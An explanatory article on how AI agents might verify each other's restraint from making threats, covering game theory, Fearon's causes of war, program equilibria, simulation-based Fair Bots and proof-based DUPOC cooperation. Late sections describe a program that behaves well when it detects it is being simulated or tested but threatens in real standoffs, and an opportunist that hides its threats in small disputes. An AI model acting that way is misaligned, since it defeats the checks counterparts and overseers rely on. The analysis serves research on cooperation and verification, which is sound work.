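# How AI agents could verify each other's restraint from making threats

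## What threat restraint is and why a counterpart would need to check it

Threat restraint is a stable disposition not to make threats or carry them out, even when doing so would benefit the agent. Philosophers, economists and scholars of war have long studied threats between people and states. Some AI safety researchers now ask similar questions about AI agents, software systems that act on their own to pursue goals for a person, a firm or a government, because these agents may come to bargain with one another over things they both want. If two agents can damage each other, both may do better if neither makes threats. But an agent that is willing to hold back only if its counterpart, the agent on the other side, does the same needs evidence that it will, and the counterpart's word is poor evidence. Because AI agents are software, one could let the other inspect the decision-maker itself,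 which people and states cannot do.

### What counts as a threat

A threat is a declared or built-in policy of harming another agent unless it meets a demand, even though carrying out the harm would leave the threatener worse off too. Suppose two AI agents run the computing clusters of rival firms, and both claim the same block of electricity supply. One agent makes a threat if it announces that it will jam the other's network unless the other drops its claim, although the jamming would also take down part of its own network.

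Much of the modern discussion starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1969 gave conditions for one party coercing another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* gives a simplified version, in which the coercer wants to keep the target from doing something and communicates a claim that it will make doing it less desirable to the target than not doing it. The target finds the claim credible and refrains, partly for that reason. The definition above does not require the target to comply, since a threat that fails is still a threat, and failed threats are the ones that end in harm. It also covers unannounced policies, because a program can contain a policy that nobody has announced.

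The cost to the threatener matters because it makes the threat harder to believe. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, focuses on threats that commit a country to something it might prefer not to do, and that it must therefore make persuasive. The cost can even exceed the damage to the opponent. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sets out to disprove the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than it hurts the side that carries it out.

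A threat differs from a warning and from a refusal to trade. A warning reports a harm that the speaker is not using to pressure the listener, as when one cluster agent tells the other that its cooling system is about to fail. Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening* argues that this difference matters morally, because a credible bluff is likely to be more wrongful, and wrongful in a different way, than a deliberately false warning about some other source of harm. A refusal to trade withholds a benefit. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but on Harry Frankfurt's view, as the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) explains it, the merchant is only making a poorer offer. The line between a threat and a poorer offer is disputed, because what counts as "worse off" depends on the situation used for comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to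 Coercion* describe an account on which a man coerces his neighbour merely by offering to give up, for a fee, a television habit that the neighbour disapproves of.

Self-defence harms another agent to stop an attack, and it can leave the defender better off because of the damage it prevents. Schelling draws a similar distinction, which he calls very tentative, between a nation's homeland and everything abroad. Threats to defend the homeland are credible even if nobody states them.

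### Four dispositions, and the difference from a commitment

An agent that makes no threats may still have one in force that its developers built in or that an earlier version of the agent issued. Threat restraint therefore covers carrying out threats as well as making them. An agent can also make threats freely and never carry them out.

Under standard theory, rational agents should be of this bluffing type unless something binds them. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI describes a small threat game. The target gives in or refuses, and after a refusal the threatener carries out the threat or drops it. Carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off and can no longer change the refusal, so a threatener that looks only at its interests from that point on will drop it. A target that reasons this far ahead will refuse.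 People do not reliably behave this way. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split of some money, and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits, which amounts to carrying out a threat that loses them money. The agenda suggests that AI systems with some humanlike heuristics might do the same. So a counterpart cannot assume that a threat is empty just because carrying it out would be irrational.

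An agent that never gives in when threatened can still make many threats of its own. Refusing to give in protects the agent, because others have less to gain from threatening it, but a counterpart can't infer from this whether it is safe from the agent.

Threat restraint does not require an agent to give up retaliation. A policy of answering attacks with harm does have the form of a threat, one whose only demand is "do not attack", and Slantchev treats deterrence as one of the two uses of threats, alongside compellence, which means making an opponent do something. But an agent that gave up every such response would invite exploitation. Conditional restraint, which an agent shows only towards counterparts it has found to be restrained in return, matters most for the rest of the subject.

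An agent's disposition is what it tends to do, while a commitment is what it has bound itself to do, by removing an option or attaching a penalty to it. The usual example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. That driver may have been timid by disposition, but can no longer swerve. An agent might also be peaceable without having bound itself to anything, and then its counterpart has to assess its character because there is no device to inspect.

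The distinction between a disposition and a commitment is less clear for software. An agent that can rewrite its own goals can deliberately give itself a new disposition, and if the change is hard to undo, it works like a commitment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an advanced AI might alter its utility function (the numerical ranking of outcomes that it tries to maximise) in order to promise, threaten or resist blackmail more effectively. They add that other agents must be able to observe the function at least in part, since a change that nobody can detect wins no concessions.

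### The standoff game

A simple game shows why restraint is valuable and hard to get. Two agents each choose to Refrain or to Threaten without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

| | Counterpart Refrains | Counterpart Threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent Refrains** | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| **Agent Threatens** | 8, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both Refrain, they settle the dispute and get 5 each. If only one Threatens, it extracts most of what is at stake and gets 8, while the other gets 1. If both Threaten, they carry out some of the threats and get 2 each.

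If the counterpart refrains, the agent gets 8 by threatening and 5 by refraining. If the counterpart threatens, the agent gets 2 by threatening and 1 by refraining. Threatening is therefore better for the agent whatever the counterpart does, and by symmetry the same is true for the counterpart. Two agents that each pick the better option get 2 each, although they would get 5 each if both refrained. This is the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known example in game theory of individual advantage leading to a result that nobody wants.

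The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda instead models commitments to threaten as a game of chicken, where mutual threats are the worst result for both agents. Replacing the 2s with 0s produces such a game. An agent sure that its counterpart will threaten would then give way and get 1 rather than 0, but an agent sure that its counterpart will show restraint would still threaten, because 8 is more than 5.

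A counterpart cannot show that it is restrained just by saying "I will refrain". A restrained agent has a reason to say this, since it gets 5 if the listener refrains and 1 if the listener threatens. An agent that plans to threaten also has a reason to say it, since it gets 8 if the listener refrains and 2 if the listener threatens. Because both kinds of agent would say it, hearing it should not change the listener's estimate of what the speaker will do. Hobbes held that "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle men's ambition" without some coercive power behind them, and two AI agents in a serious dispute may have no such power above them.

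Even if the announcement is true and the listener knows it, the listener still does better by threatening. Let p be the probability that the counterpart refrains, and suppose that the counterpart's choice does not depend on the listener's. Refrain then yields 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, and Threaten yields 8p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 6p. The advantage of threatening is 1 + 2p, which rises from 1 when the counterpart is sure to threaten to 3 when it is sure to refrain. Better evidence that a counterpart will refrain unconditionally therefore gives the listener more reason to threaten it.

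Restraint becomes the better choice if the counterpart refrains from threatening restrained agents but threatens all others, because the agent then gets 5 for restraint and 2 otherwise. This requires the counterpart to be able to see what the agent is disposed to do and to base its behaviour on what it sees. The agent also needs evidence that the counterpart has this conditional policy, or it risks ending up with 1.

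The same holds with the roles swapped, so each agent has to be able to verify the other. Suppose only one can inspect the other. If the inspected agent refrains regardless, the inspector can threaten it and get 8. If the inspected agent refrains only when it has evidence that the inspector will too, it threatens, because it has no such evidence. An agent that wants a peaceful outcome therefore has reason to let the other inspect it, as well as to inspect the other.

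### Private information and the inability to commit

The standoff game is a simplified case of a question political scientists ask about war. War destroys lives and resources, so for any war there should be some settlement, close to the result the fighting would produce, that would have left both sides better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders fail to reach such a settlement. He argued that most familiar answers, such as the absence of a world government or the hope of gain, do not address this question, and that two explanations remain.

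One is private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Each side knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other does not, and each gains in bargaining by appearing tougher than it is. Honest statements are then hard to tell from bluffs. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

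Openness can also be dangerous. Fearon's other main case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Before the war, Russia badly underrated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct the mistake by saying its forces were good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

The other explanation is that the two sides cannot commit to a deal. Both may know everything relevant and still fight, because one of them would have reason to break any deal they made. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer mutual peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can commit to not shooting.

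His formal version of the problem is short. Let two states dispute a prize worth 1, and let each have an even chance of winning a war that costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each, so every division that gives a side between 0.4 and 0.6 beats war for both. Now let striking first raise a state's chance of victory to 0.65, and let being struck first lower it to 0.35. A surprise attack is worth 0.55 to whoever launches it. Each side needs more than 0.55 of the prize to be content with peace, and there is only 1 to share. Both would still prefer many of the possible divisions to war. Neither can trust the other to keep to one. (The figures are illustrative. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages seldom destroy the whole range of workable bargains and more often narrow it.)

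Fearon allowed for a third possibility, that some prizes cannot be divided, but found it less convincing. Powell (2006) later argued that such cases are also commitment problems. *War Is in the Error Term* accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient. On that view, whether a particular dispute ends in fighting is close to random. If so, removing one of the conditions is still very valuable, but the conditions should not be expected to predict individual conflicts.

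An agent may doubt a counterpart's restraint because it cannot see whether the counterpart is disposed to threaten, and because even a counterpart that fully intends to hold back may be unable to bind itself to do so. An inspection that revealed a stable disposition toward restraint would address both problems, since that disposition would serve the same purpose as an unbreakable promise.

### Why a track record says little

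People usually judge each other's restraint from past conduct. Fearon claims that talk is empty, but notes that this conclusion changes if the parties are likely enough to meet again in similar enough circumstances for reputations to form. Serious standoffs between powerful agents may not meet these conditions, because they are rare and differ from the everyday disputes in which agents build up a record.

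A counterpart could be an opportunist that would threaten in a major standoff but does so in only one in a thousand small disputes. If it is equally likely to be this opportunist or a truly restrained agent, observing a hundred small disputes without a threat raises the probability that it is restrained from 50 per cent to only about 52.5 per cent. The restrained agent would always produce that record, but the opportunist would also produce it about 90 per cent of the time. An opportunist that plans ahead will avoid threats in small disputes on purpose, so a spotless record can't distinguish it from a restrained agent.

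Repetition also discourages bad conduct, because the victim can retaliate in the next round. This fails when the first loss is final. Fearon observes that no amount of expected future play solves the gunslingers' problem, because the one who trusts wrongly may not survive to retaliate.

### Why AI agents might do better

In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk began a series of posts with *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, on conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broad abilities). In another post in the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) take up Fearon's puzzle. They define costly conflict as an outcome to which all the agents involved would prefer some other outcome, and ask why intelligent, rational agents would ever end up in such a conflict.

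They keep private information and inability to commit as causes of conflict, and add miscoordination. Two agents may each commit to a demand before knowing what the other has committed to, and the demands may clash. Better ways to disclose information do not prevent this by themselves. They also do not help when an agent places no value on avoiding the conflict, for instance because it spitefully wants the other to lose.

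Clifton and colleagues see reason for optimism about the two explanations taken from Fearon, though. AGIs could let their counterparts examine copies of them until satisfied about what commitments are in place, although verifying that a copy is genuine is a further problem. Copies might even avoid the difficulty Japan faced in 1904. Each agent would send a copy, and the copies would inspect one another and send back only the information needed to reach a bargain, so that neither original learns the other's weak points.

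AI agents can be easier to check than human negotiators because code can be copied, read and run, whereas a human mind cannot be copied for inspection. If a program is short and explicit, a reader can work out what it will do in situations that have never come up. A running copy can also be put through a thousand simulated standoffs of a kind the original may face only once. These simulations supply observations that a track record lacks, provided the copy behaves in them as the original would in a real standoff.

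There are good reasons to doubt that this will let AI agents understand each other in practice. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that early discussions of AI safety tended to assume elegant systems with compact, readable goals, whereas recent progress has come from training large systems that may turn out as messy and opaque as brains. Knowing a network's full wiring does not guarantee understanding it. After years of work, researchers still cannot explain most of what the 302-neuron network of the nematode worm *C. elegans* does.

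Humans also have advantages. They share an evolutionary history and adaptations for social life, while AI systems trained separately by different methods might be more alien to one another than any two people are. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda, anger in people can be a credible signal of intent, one that AI systems have not evolved. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* lists the uninterpretability of AI systems among the reasons information failures are especially likely in conflict between AI and humans.

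Clifton and colleagues give three further reasons for caution. Building a more transparent successor may take time and resources that an agent in a tight race cannot spare. Agents may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can scrutinise a rival's inner workings. And running resource-intensive simulations of very complex agents may be the only way to learn how willing they are to fight.

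Unlike people, software can still hand over an exact copy of itself, but a counterpart that receives the copy may well not understand it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a possible future in which early systems are poor at making themselves believed, despite being superhuman in other respects. Later systems are much better at it because they have been redesigned for transparency, in order to gain more from trade. This scenario is speculative, but it fits the worry of Clifton and colleagues that the dangerous period comes early.

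### Program games

The cleanest way to study the question is to assume the understanding and see what follows. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the program game, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action for its own player. In the standoff game, a submission could be "Refrain regardless of the other program", or a rule that Refrains only if the other program passes some test.

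A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Two programs that always Threaten form an equilibrium, since a player who switches to any other program gets at most 2. Two programs that always Refrain do not, because either player could submit "always Threaten" and raise their payoff from 5 to 8. Mutual restraint can be an equilibrium only if the programs respond to each other's code, so that a player who submits a threatening program loses the other's restraint.

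The model makes strong assumptions. The program that each player reads is, by definition, the program that acts, and in most of this work the players also know each other's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, notes that the literature had neglected private information, the first of Fearon's two explanations, and extends the framework to let agents reveal it conditionally. On the commitment problem, the basic model already gives a clear result. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium when both players use a very simple program that Refrains only towards an exact copy of itself.

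## Checking restraint by comparing or simulating programs

The exact-copy program reads its counterpart's source code, Refrains if the code matches its own character for character, and Threatens otherwise. Tennenholtz used it when he introduced program games. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Oesterheld (2022) credits earlier versions to Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998.

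In the standoff game, two players who submit this program get 5 each. If one of them switches to a program that Threatens, the other player's program finds a mismatch and Threatens too, so the player who switched gets 2 instead of 5. No other replacement does better, because the other player's program Threatens every program except a copy of itself, and a player can get at most 2 against a threat.

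### Why matching text is fragile

The comparison never passes a program that would threaten the agent using it, but it also rejects almost every restrained program. If one developer adds a comment to the code or writes the same rule in a different programming language, two restrained agents threaten each other and end up with 2 each. Oesterheld said in episode 49 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026) that an extra space is enough to make the comparison fail, and so is writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" where the other player wrote "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect".

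Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the text of a program, but this is much harder for developers who work separately, perhaps years apart, on programs that do far more than play one game. Exact copies are more common among AI agents than among people, since two copies of one language model might easily end up on opposite sides of a dispute. But if two firms run the same model under different written instructions, their programs differ, and a strict comparison would lead the two agents to act against each other.

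A looser check is to search the other program's code for a particular phrase. Programmers have tried this in tournaments where short programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to each other's code. Filan took part in one where many entries cooperated with any program containing a string that, on its own, meant "I will cooperate with you". In an earlier tournament, as Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained the words that other entries searched for but defected anyway. A stricter comparison would exclude such programs, but it would also reject programs that differ in harmless ways.

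### Running the counterpart's program

An agent can avoid both problems by checking what the counterpart's program does instead of how its code is written. The obvious way is to run that program against the agent's own and copy the result, choosing Refrain if the simulated counterpart Refrains and Threaten if it Threatens. A player who knows it faces such a program has good reason to refrain.

The method also works on programs that nobody understands. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that proving anything about what a large neural network will do may be difficult or impossible, but an agent can simulate the network by running it.

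Simulation fails when both agents submit the simulating program. Agent A's program runs B's program to determine its action. Inside that simulation, B's program runs A's program, which starts another simulation of B's program, and so on. No program in the chain can act until the next one has acted, so neither agent ever reaches a decision.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a small fix. With some small probability ε, the program Refrains without looking at the counterpart. Otherwise it simulates the counterpart and copies the result, as before. He called it the ε-grounded Fair Bot because the occasional unconditional move eventually ends the chain of simulations.

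If ε is 0.1 and both agents run this program, A's program draws a random number and Refrains at once one time in ten. Otherwise it simulates B's program, which makes its own draw and either Refrains at once, again one time in ten, or simulates A's program in turn. Eventually some program in the chain draws the one-in-ten result and Refrains. The program simulating it copies that answer, as does each program further up the chain, so A's real program also Refrains.

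The chain of simulations reaches an nth simulation only if n draws in a row favour simulating, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For any ε above zero, this falls towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. At ε = 0.1, the chance of reaching a tenth simulation is about 35 per cent, and the chance of reaching a fiftieth is about half of one per cent. Every chain that ends does so with Refrain, so two players who submit this program both Refrain with probability 1 and get 5 each.

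The move the program makes without copying must be the peaceful one. If the program instead threatened with probability ε and otherwise copied, then by the same reasoning, two such programs would always threaten each other.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The outright Refrain corresponds to the first round, and the simulation to the round just played. The program thus gets the benefit of repetition in a standoff that happens only once.

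### How large ε can be

A player might try to exploit the outright Refrain by submitting a program that always threatens. With probability ε the other program refrains and the player gets 8. Otherwise the other program also threatens and the player gets 2. The expected payoff is 8ε + 2(1 − ε), or 2 + 6ε, which is no more than the 5 the player would get from restraint as long as ε is at most 0.5.

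That limit is too generous, because a player can also submit a program that threatens only some of the time. Suppose it threatens with probability q, using a random draw that the counterpart can't see. A simulation of it then also threatens with probability q, so the ε-grounded program threatens with probability (1 − ε)q. If q is small, the counterpart is almost certainly refraining when the player makes a real threat, so each threat raises the player's payoff by 3, from 5 to 8. The player is almost certainly refraining when the counterpart retaliates, so each retaliation lowers the player's payoff by 4, from 5 to 1. Occasional threats therefore benefit the player if 3q is more than 4(1 − ε)q, which happens when ε is above 0.25.

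The exact expected payoff is 5 − (1 − 4ε)q − 2(1 − ε)q², where q is the probability that the program threatens. When ε is 0.25 or less, this never exceeds 5, so mutual restraint is a program equilibrium. When ε is 0.4, a program that threatens a quarter of the time earns 5.075, slightly more than the 5 a restrained program earns, while one that always threatens earns only 4.4.

The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. In this game, the equilibrium holds for ε up to two-thirds. Defecting gains a player exactly 1 whatever the other does, so the limit is the same for players who defect occasionally and players who always defect.

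These figures also show that simulation can deter threats without reliably detecting them. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an agent threatens in one standoff out of a hundred. The counterpart's simulation and the real standoff use separate random draws, so a threat in one doesn't predict a threat in the other. The counterpart therefore Refrains in more than 99 per cent of the standoffs where the agent really makes a threat. The agent still loses slightly on average, because it sometimes suffers retaliation in standoffs where it made no threat. This is enough to discourage a player that calculates its expected payoff, but it gives the counterpart little protection if a single undeterred threat is catastrophic.

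### Running cost

A smaller ε leaves less to exploit but makes the chain of simulations longer. Two ε-grounded programs need an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations for each decision.

| ε | Average number of simulations | Payoff to a program that always threatens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 2.06 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2.006 |

Simulating a short program takes very little computing, but each simulation of a large AI system may take as much as the decision itself. The table suggests that agents in this game have little reason to choose a very small ε, since at ε = 0.1 an agent that always threatens already gets barely half of what it would get by showing restraint.

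Filan suggested to Oesterheld that these repeated simulations were wasteful, and Oesterheld largely agreed. He proposed borrowing an idea from compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions and often simplify it in the process. A compiler that recognised two ε-grounded programs could determine that the chain of simulations only passes a Refrain back up, and output Refrain without running any of them. But the compiler would have to recognise the counterpart's code as an ε-grounded program, which might not be possible if the counterpart is a large neural network.

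Agents would also need a rule for counterparts whose programs never finish. Theorists usually exclude such programs or assign them a default action, such as defection. In practice, an agent could set a limit and treat any longer run as a threat. With ε at 0.1, a limit of 100 nested simulations would wrongly cut off a pair of restrained agents about once in 40,000 runs.

### Which counterparts the check accepts

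The ε-grounded program gives the same response to any two programs that behave alike towards it, so comments, spacing and programming language make no difference. The two players can also choose different values of ε. Oesterheld shows that the program also reaches mutual cooperation with several programs that search for a proof that their counterpart will cooperate. It does not reach mutual cooperation with the exact-copy program, which Threatens because the ε-grounded program's text differs from its own, and the ε-grounded program usually copies the threat.

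An ε-grounded program also Refrains towards a counterpart that Refrains unconditionally, although its owner could get 8 by threatening. Filan found this disappointing in a program meant to serve its owner. Oesterheld was less sure, because the counterpart may only look naive. Its owner could have chosen at random between several programs, including one that always cooperates and another that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. A program that exploits the first would then fare badly against the second. He conceded that in a real tournament, where many entries are badly written, exploiting unconditional cooperators is usually the better choice.

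It is hard for a program to exploit only the counterparts that Refrain unconditionally, because it would have to find out whether a counterpart would still Refrain if threatened. Running the counterpart against another program that always threatens does not answer this, since the counterpart may treat that program differently. This difficulty matters little to a player that mainly wants to avoid mutual threats, because a check that accepts unconditional restraint does not penalize peaceful agents.

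### More than two agents, and shared random numbers

The repair fails if an agent has two counterparts and simulates both. Each simulated program starts two further simulations with probability 1 − ε, so for small ε the simulations multiply faster than they finish. Cooper and colleagues show that the process then ends with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine when ε is 0.1.

Simulating one counterpart chosen at random is sometimes enough. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where defection hurts everyone, each program can copy the player it simulates, and with the payoffs that Cooper and colleagues use, cooperation is stable for ε up to one-third. Simulating one player isn't enough when the punishment has to fall on a particular player. In another of their games, the first player can punish only by taking money from the second player and giving it to the third, or the reverse.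 If the first player simulates the second and sees it defect, it cannot tell whether the second player defected unprovoked or was punishing the third.

Their solution is to make all the simulations stop together. Every program reads the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If there are none, the program acts immediately. If there are four, it simulates all the programs, including itself, with the first number removed from the sequence, then with the first two removed, and so on up to four. The simulated programs count fewer numbers and so run fewer simulations themselves, which keeps the nesting to at most four levels. The original program then has a simulated history of four rounds and can respond to all of it, for example by refraining until the first threat and threatening in every round after that.

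Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this kind, if they share random numbers, can support almost every outcome that exact matching can. To qualify, an outcome must give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In the standoff game that payoff is 2, so mutual restraint qualifies, but so does an outcome in which one agent averages 7 and the other about 2.3.

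The number of simulations still multiplies at each level, and for small ε the average running time is infinite even though the process is certain to finish. But most of the simulations are duplicates, so a program that stores and reuses each result has a finite average running time, which grows only as a power of 1/ε.

Sharing random numbers requires the players to agree on a source of randomness and how to use it, which brings back some of the need to coordinate that made exact matching fragile. Filan observed that there are many public sources and no obvious one to choose, and Oesterheld accepted this as a drawback of the newer method. If players pick somewhat different values of ε, the programs still finish, but the guarantees about outcomes no longer apply. The scheme also punishes programs for using private random numbers, because an agent could use them to hide a threat, though an agent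 may also have innocent uses for them, such as choosing a password.

Without a shared source of random numbers, simulation supports fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who grabs more than its share while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, the loot is split evenly and everyone gets 9 after fees, whatever the third does. Suppose the first pirate grabs with probability three-quarters. The other two may simulate this and respond with lawyers, but their simulations use different random numbers, so often only one of them hires a lawyer, which achieves nothing. The first pirate then averages 10.75. If the others respond by grabbing instead, it still averages about 10.66. Both averages exceed the 10 it gets from cooperating, so full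 cooperation breaks down. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program relying purely on simulation can sustain it without shared random numbers.

This problem does not arise between two agents in a standoff, because each has only one counterpart to punish it. Cooper and colleagues' general guarantee for private random numbers covers games where each player's choice adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others choose. It does not cover the standoff game, because threatening gains an agent 3 against a refraining counterpart but only 1 against a threatening one. However, the calculation above shows that the original ε-grounded program is sufficient for mutual restraint.

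Some two-player outcomes need a more thorough check. In one of the trust games that Cooper and colleagues analyse, the first player has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to the second player. Money sent doubles to 6, and the second player either keeps it all or returns 4. If the first player checks only one simulation, a second player that is greedy with a small probability q gains 4 extra dollars each time it keeps everything and loses only the 2 dollars from a fair exchange each time the simulation catches it, so greed is profitable. If the first player runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both come out fair, the chance of catching greed roughly doubles and greed is no longer profitable. The first player can run both simulations because the second player's program simply plays fair and starts no simulations of its own. Only the first player needs to check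 because, unlike in the standoff game, only the second player is tempted to cheat.

### What a simulation establishes

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful simulation as a concrete computational proof of how the simulated program behaves. The proof covers only one run on one input. The program may behave differently on another input, or on another run if it makes random choices.

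The ε-grounded check runs the counterpart's program only against the agent's own program in the present game. Suppose a counterpart's program Refrains towards ε-grounded programs and Threatens everyone else. It passes the check every time, as it should, because the agent running the check gets 5. But the result doesn't show how the counterpart would treat a third agent or the same agent after a software update, or what it would do if the stakes were ten times higher. An agent that wants evidence that the counterpart's restraint is a stable disposition has to simulate many different standoffs, spend compute on each one, and still guess about the cases it left out. Exact matching has an advantage here, because an agent facing its own copy knows as much about how the counterpart would behave in other situations as it knows about itself.

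Simulation also assumes that the counterpart's program behaves the same way whether or not the standoff is real. This is reasonable within the mathematical model, because a simulated program receives the same kind of input as a real one and, as Cooper and colleagues explain, cannot count how many levels of simulation lie above it. But their proof of what simulation cannot achieve relies on a partial clue to a program's level. When a program simulates others by passing on a shortened sequence of random numbers, the simulated programs count fewer numbers than the program that runs them. A dishonest program can therefore be written to threaten only when its own count is high, and only counterparts with an even higher count ever observe this.

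Outside the model, there may be plainer clues that a program is being simulated, and some AI systems may be able to recognise when they are being tested. A program that could always tell a simulation from a real standoff would Refrain in every simulation and Threaten in reality. It would get 8, and the agent that had checked it would get 1. With ε at 0.1, even a program that recognises only about 45 per cent of simulations gains by threatening whenever it does not recognise one, provided it never mistakes a real standoff for a simulation.

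## Proving that a counterpart will refrain

Simulation fails against a program that can tell a simulated standoff from a real one, because the two are separate runs and the program can behave differently in each. An agent can avoid this problem by reasoning about its counterpart's code instead of running it, which gives the counterpart no test to recognise. If the agent proves that the code outputs Refrain on a certain input, and the counterpart receives that same input in the real standoff, then the counterpart will refrain.

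### How a program searches for a proof

Every line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check the proof. Most work on this subject uses Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers, or an extension of it. Programs, statements and proofs are all strings of symbols, and logicians can assign a number to each string. A claim such as "this program outputs Refrain on this input" then becomes a claim about numbers, whatever language the program uses.

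*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives code for the crudest kind of proof search. The search checks every string of up to k characters, in alphabetical order, to see whether it is a valid proof of the desired statement. If none is, the search reports failure.

The limit k matters even for obvious facts. A program that always Threatens will threaten its counterpart, but no formal proof of this fits into 10 characters. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be enough in any reasonable proof language.

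The crude search is far too slow, because with 100 possible characters, each extra character multiplies the number of strings by 100. Checking a given proof is fast, though, so an agent could give its counterpart the proof along with its code. Critch and colleagues point out that if the search tries the right proof first, it ends in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that smarter search methods would let such agents run on an ordinary computer. Duclaux and colleagues still call the full search computationally impractical, and work out the programs' behavior mathematically rather than running them.

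### DUPOC, which threatens unless it finds a proof

The central program in this literature is DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Rewritten for the standoff game, it reads:

```
DUPOC(k), given the counterpart's source code:
    search all proofs of at most k characters for a proof that
        "this counterpart, given the source code of DUPOC(k), Refrains"
    if the search finds one:
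        Refrain
    otherwise:
        Threaten
```

The program refers to its own source code, which a standard programming technique makes possible.

If the proof system is sound, meaning that every statement it proves is true, no counterpart can exploit DUPOC. DUPOC Refrains only after finding a proof that the counterpart Refrains, so whenever it Refrains, both get 5. Otherwise it Threatens and gets 2 or 8, never 1. The ε-grounded program, by contrast, always gives a threatener a chance ε of success.

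This safety disadvantages restrained agents with obscure code. If a counterpart Refrains but DUPOC can't prove that it will within k characters, DUPOC Threatens and the counterpart gets a payoff of 1. Critch and colleagues describe DUPOC as rewarding only "legible" cooperation, meaning cooperation that a limited search can verify.

### Why two DUPOCs both refrain

Two DUPOCs both Refrain if k is large enough, even though each Refrains only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has a clause that tells it to go first. This seems impossible because a proof would have to show that A proves that B proves that A proves, and so on, which no finite text could contain. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95 per cent predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect.

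The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "the system can prove P", and ⊢ for "the system proves". Löb's theorem says that if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

This is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" sounds harmless for any P. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If a system could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false. A sound system therefore cannot prove in general that what it proves is true, and whoever deploys a DUPOC has to take the system's soundness on trust.

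Löb's theorem is useful for statements that become true once someone proves them. Critch and colleagues mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that depends on the patient believing in it. Smullyan used the theorem to argue that such a cure must work.

Mutual restraint between two DUPOCs is a statement of this kind. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives the argument for FairBot, a DUPOC with no limit on proof length, and credits the result to Vladimir Slepnev. Let A be "the first program Refrains towards the second" and B be "the second program Refrains towards the first".

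1. If A is provable, the second program finds the proof and Refrains. So □A → B.
2. If B is provable, the first program finds the proof and Refrains. So □B → A.
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each part. So if "A and B" is provable, both programs Refrain: □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. The system can prove line 3, because it follows from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B".

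Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs Refrain.

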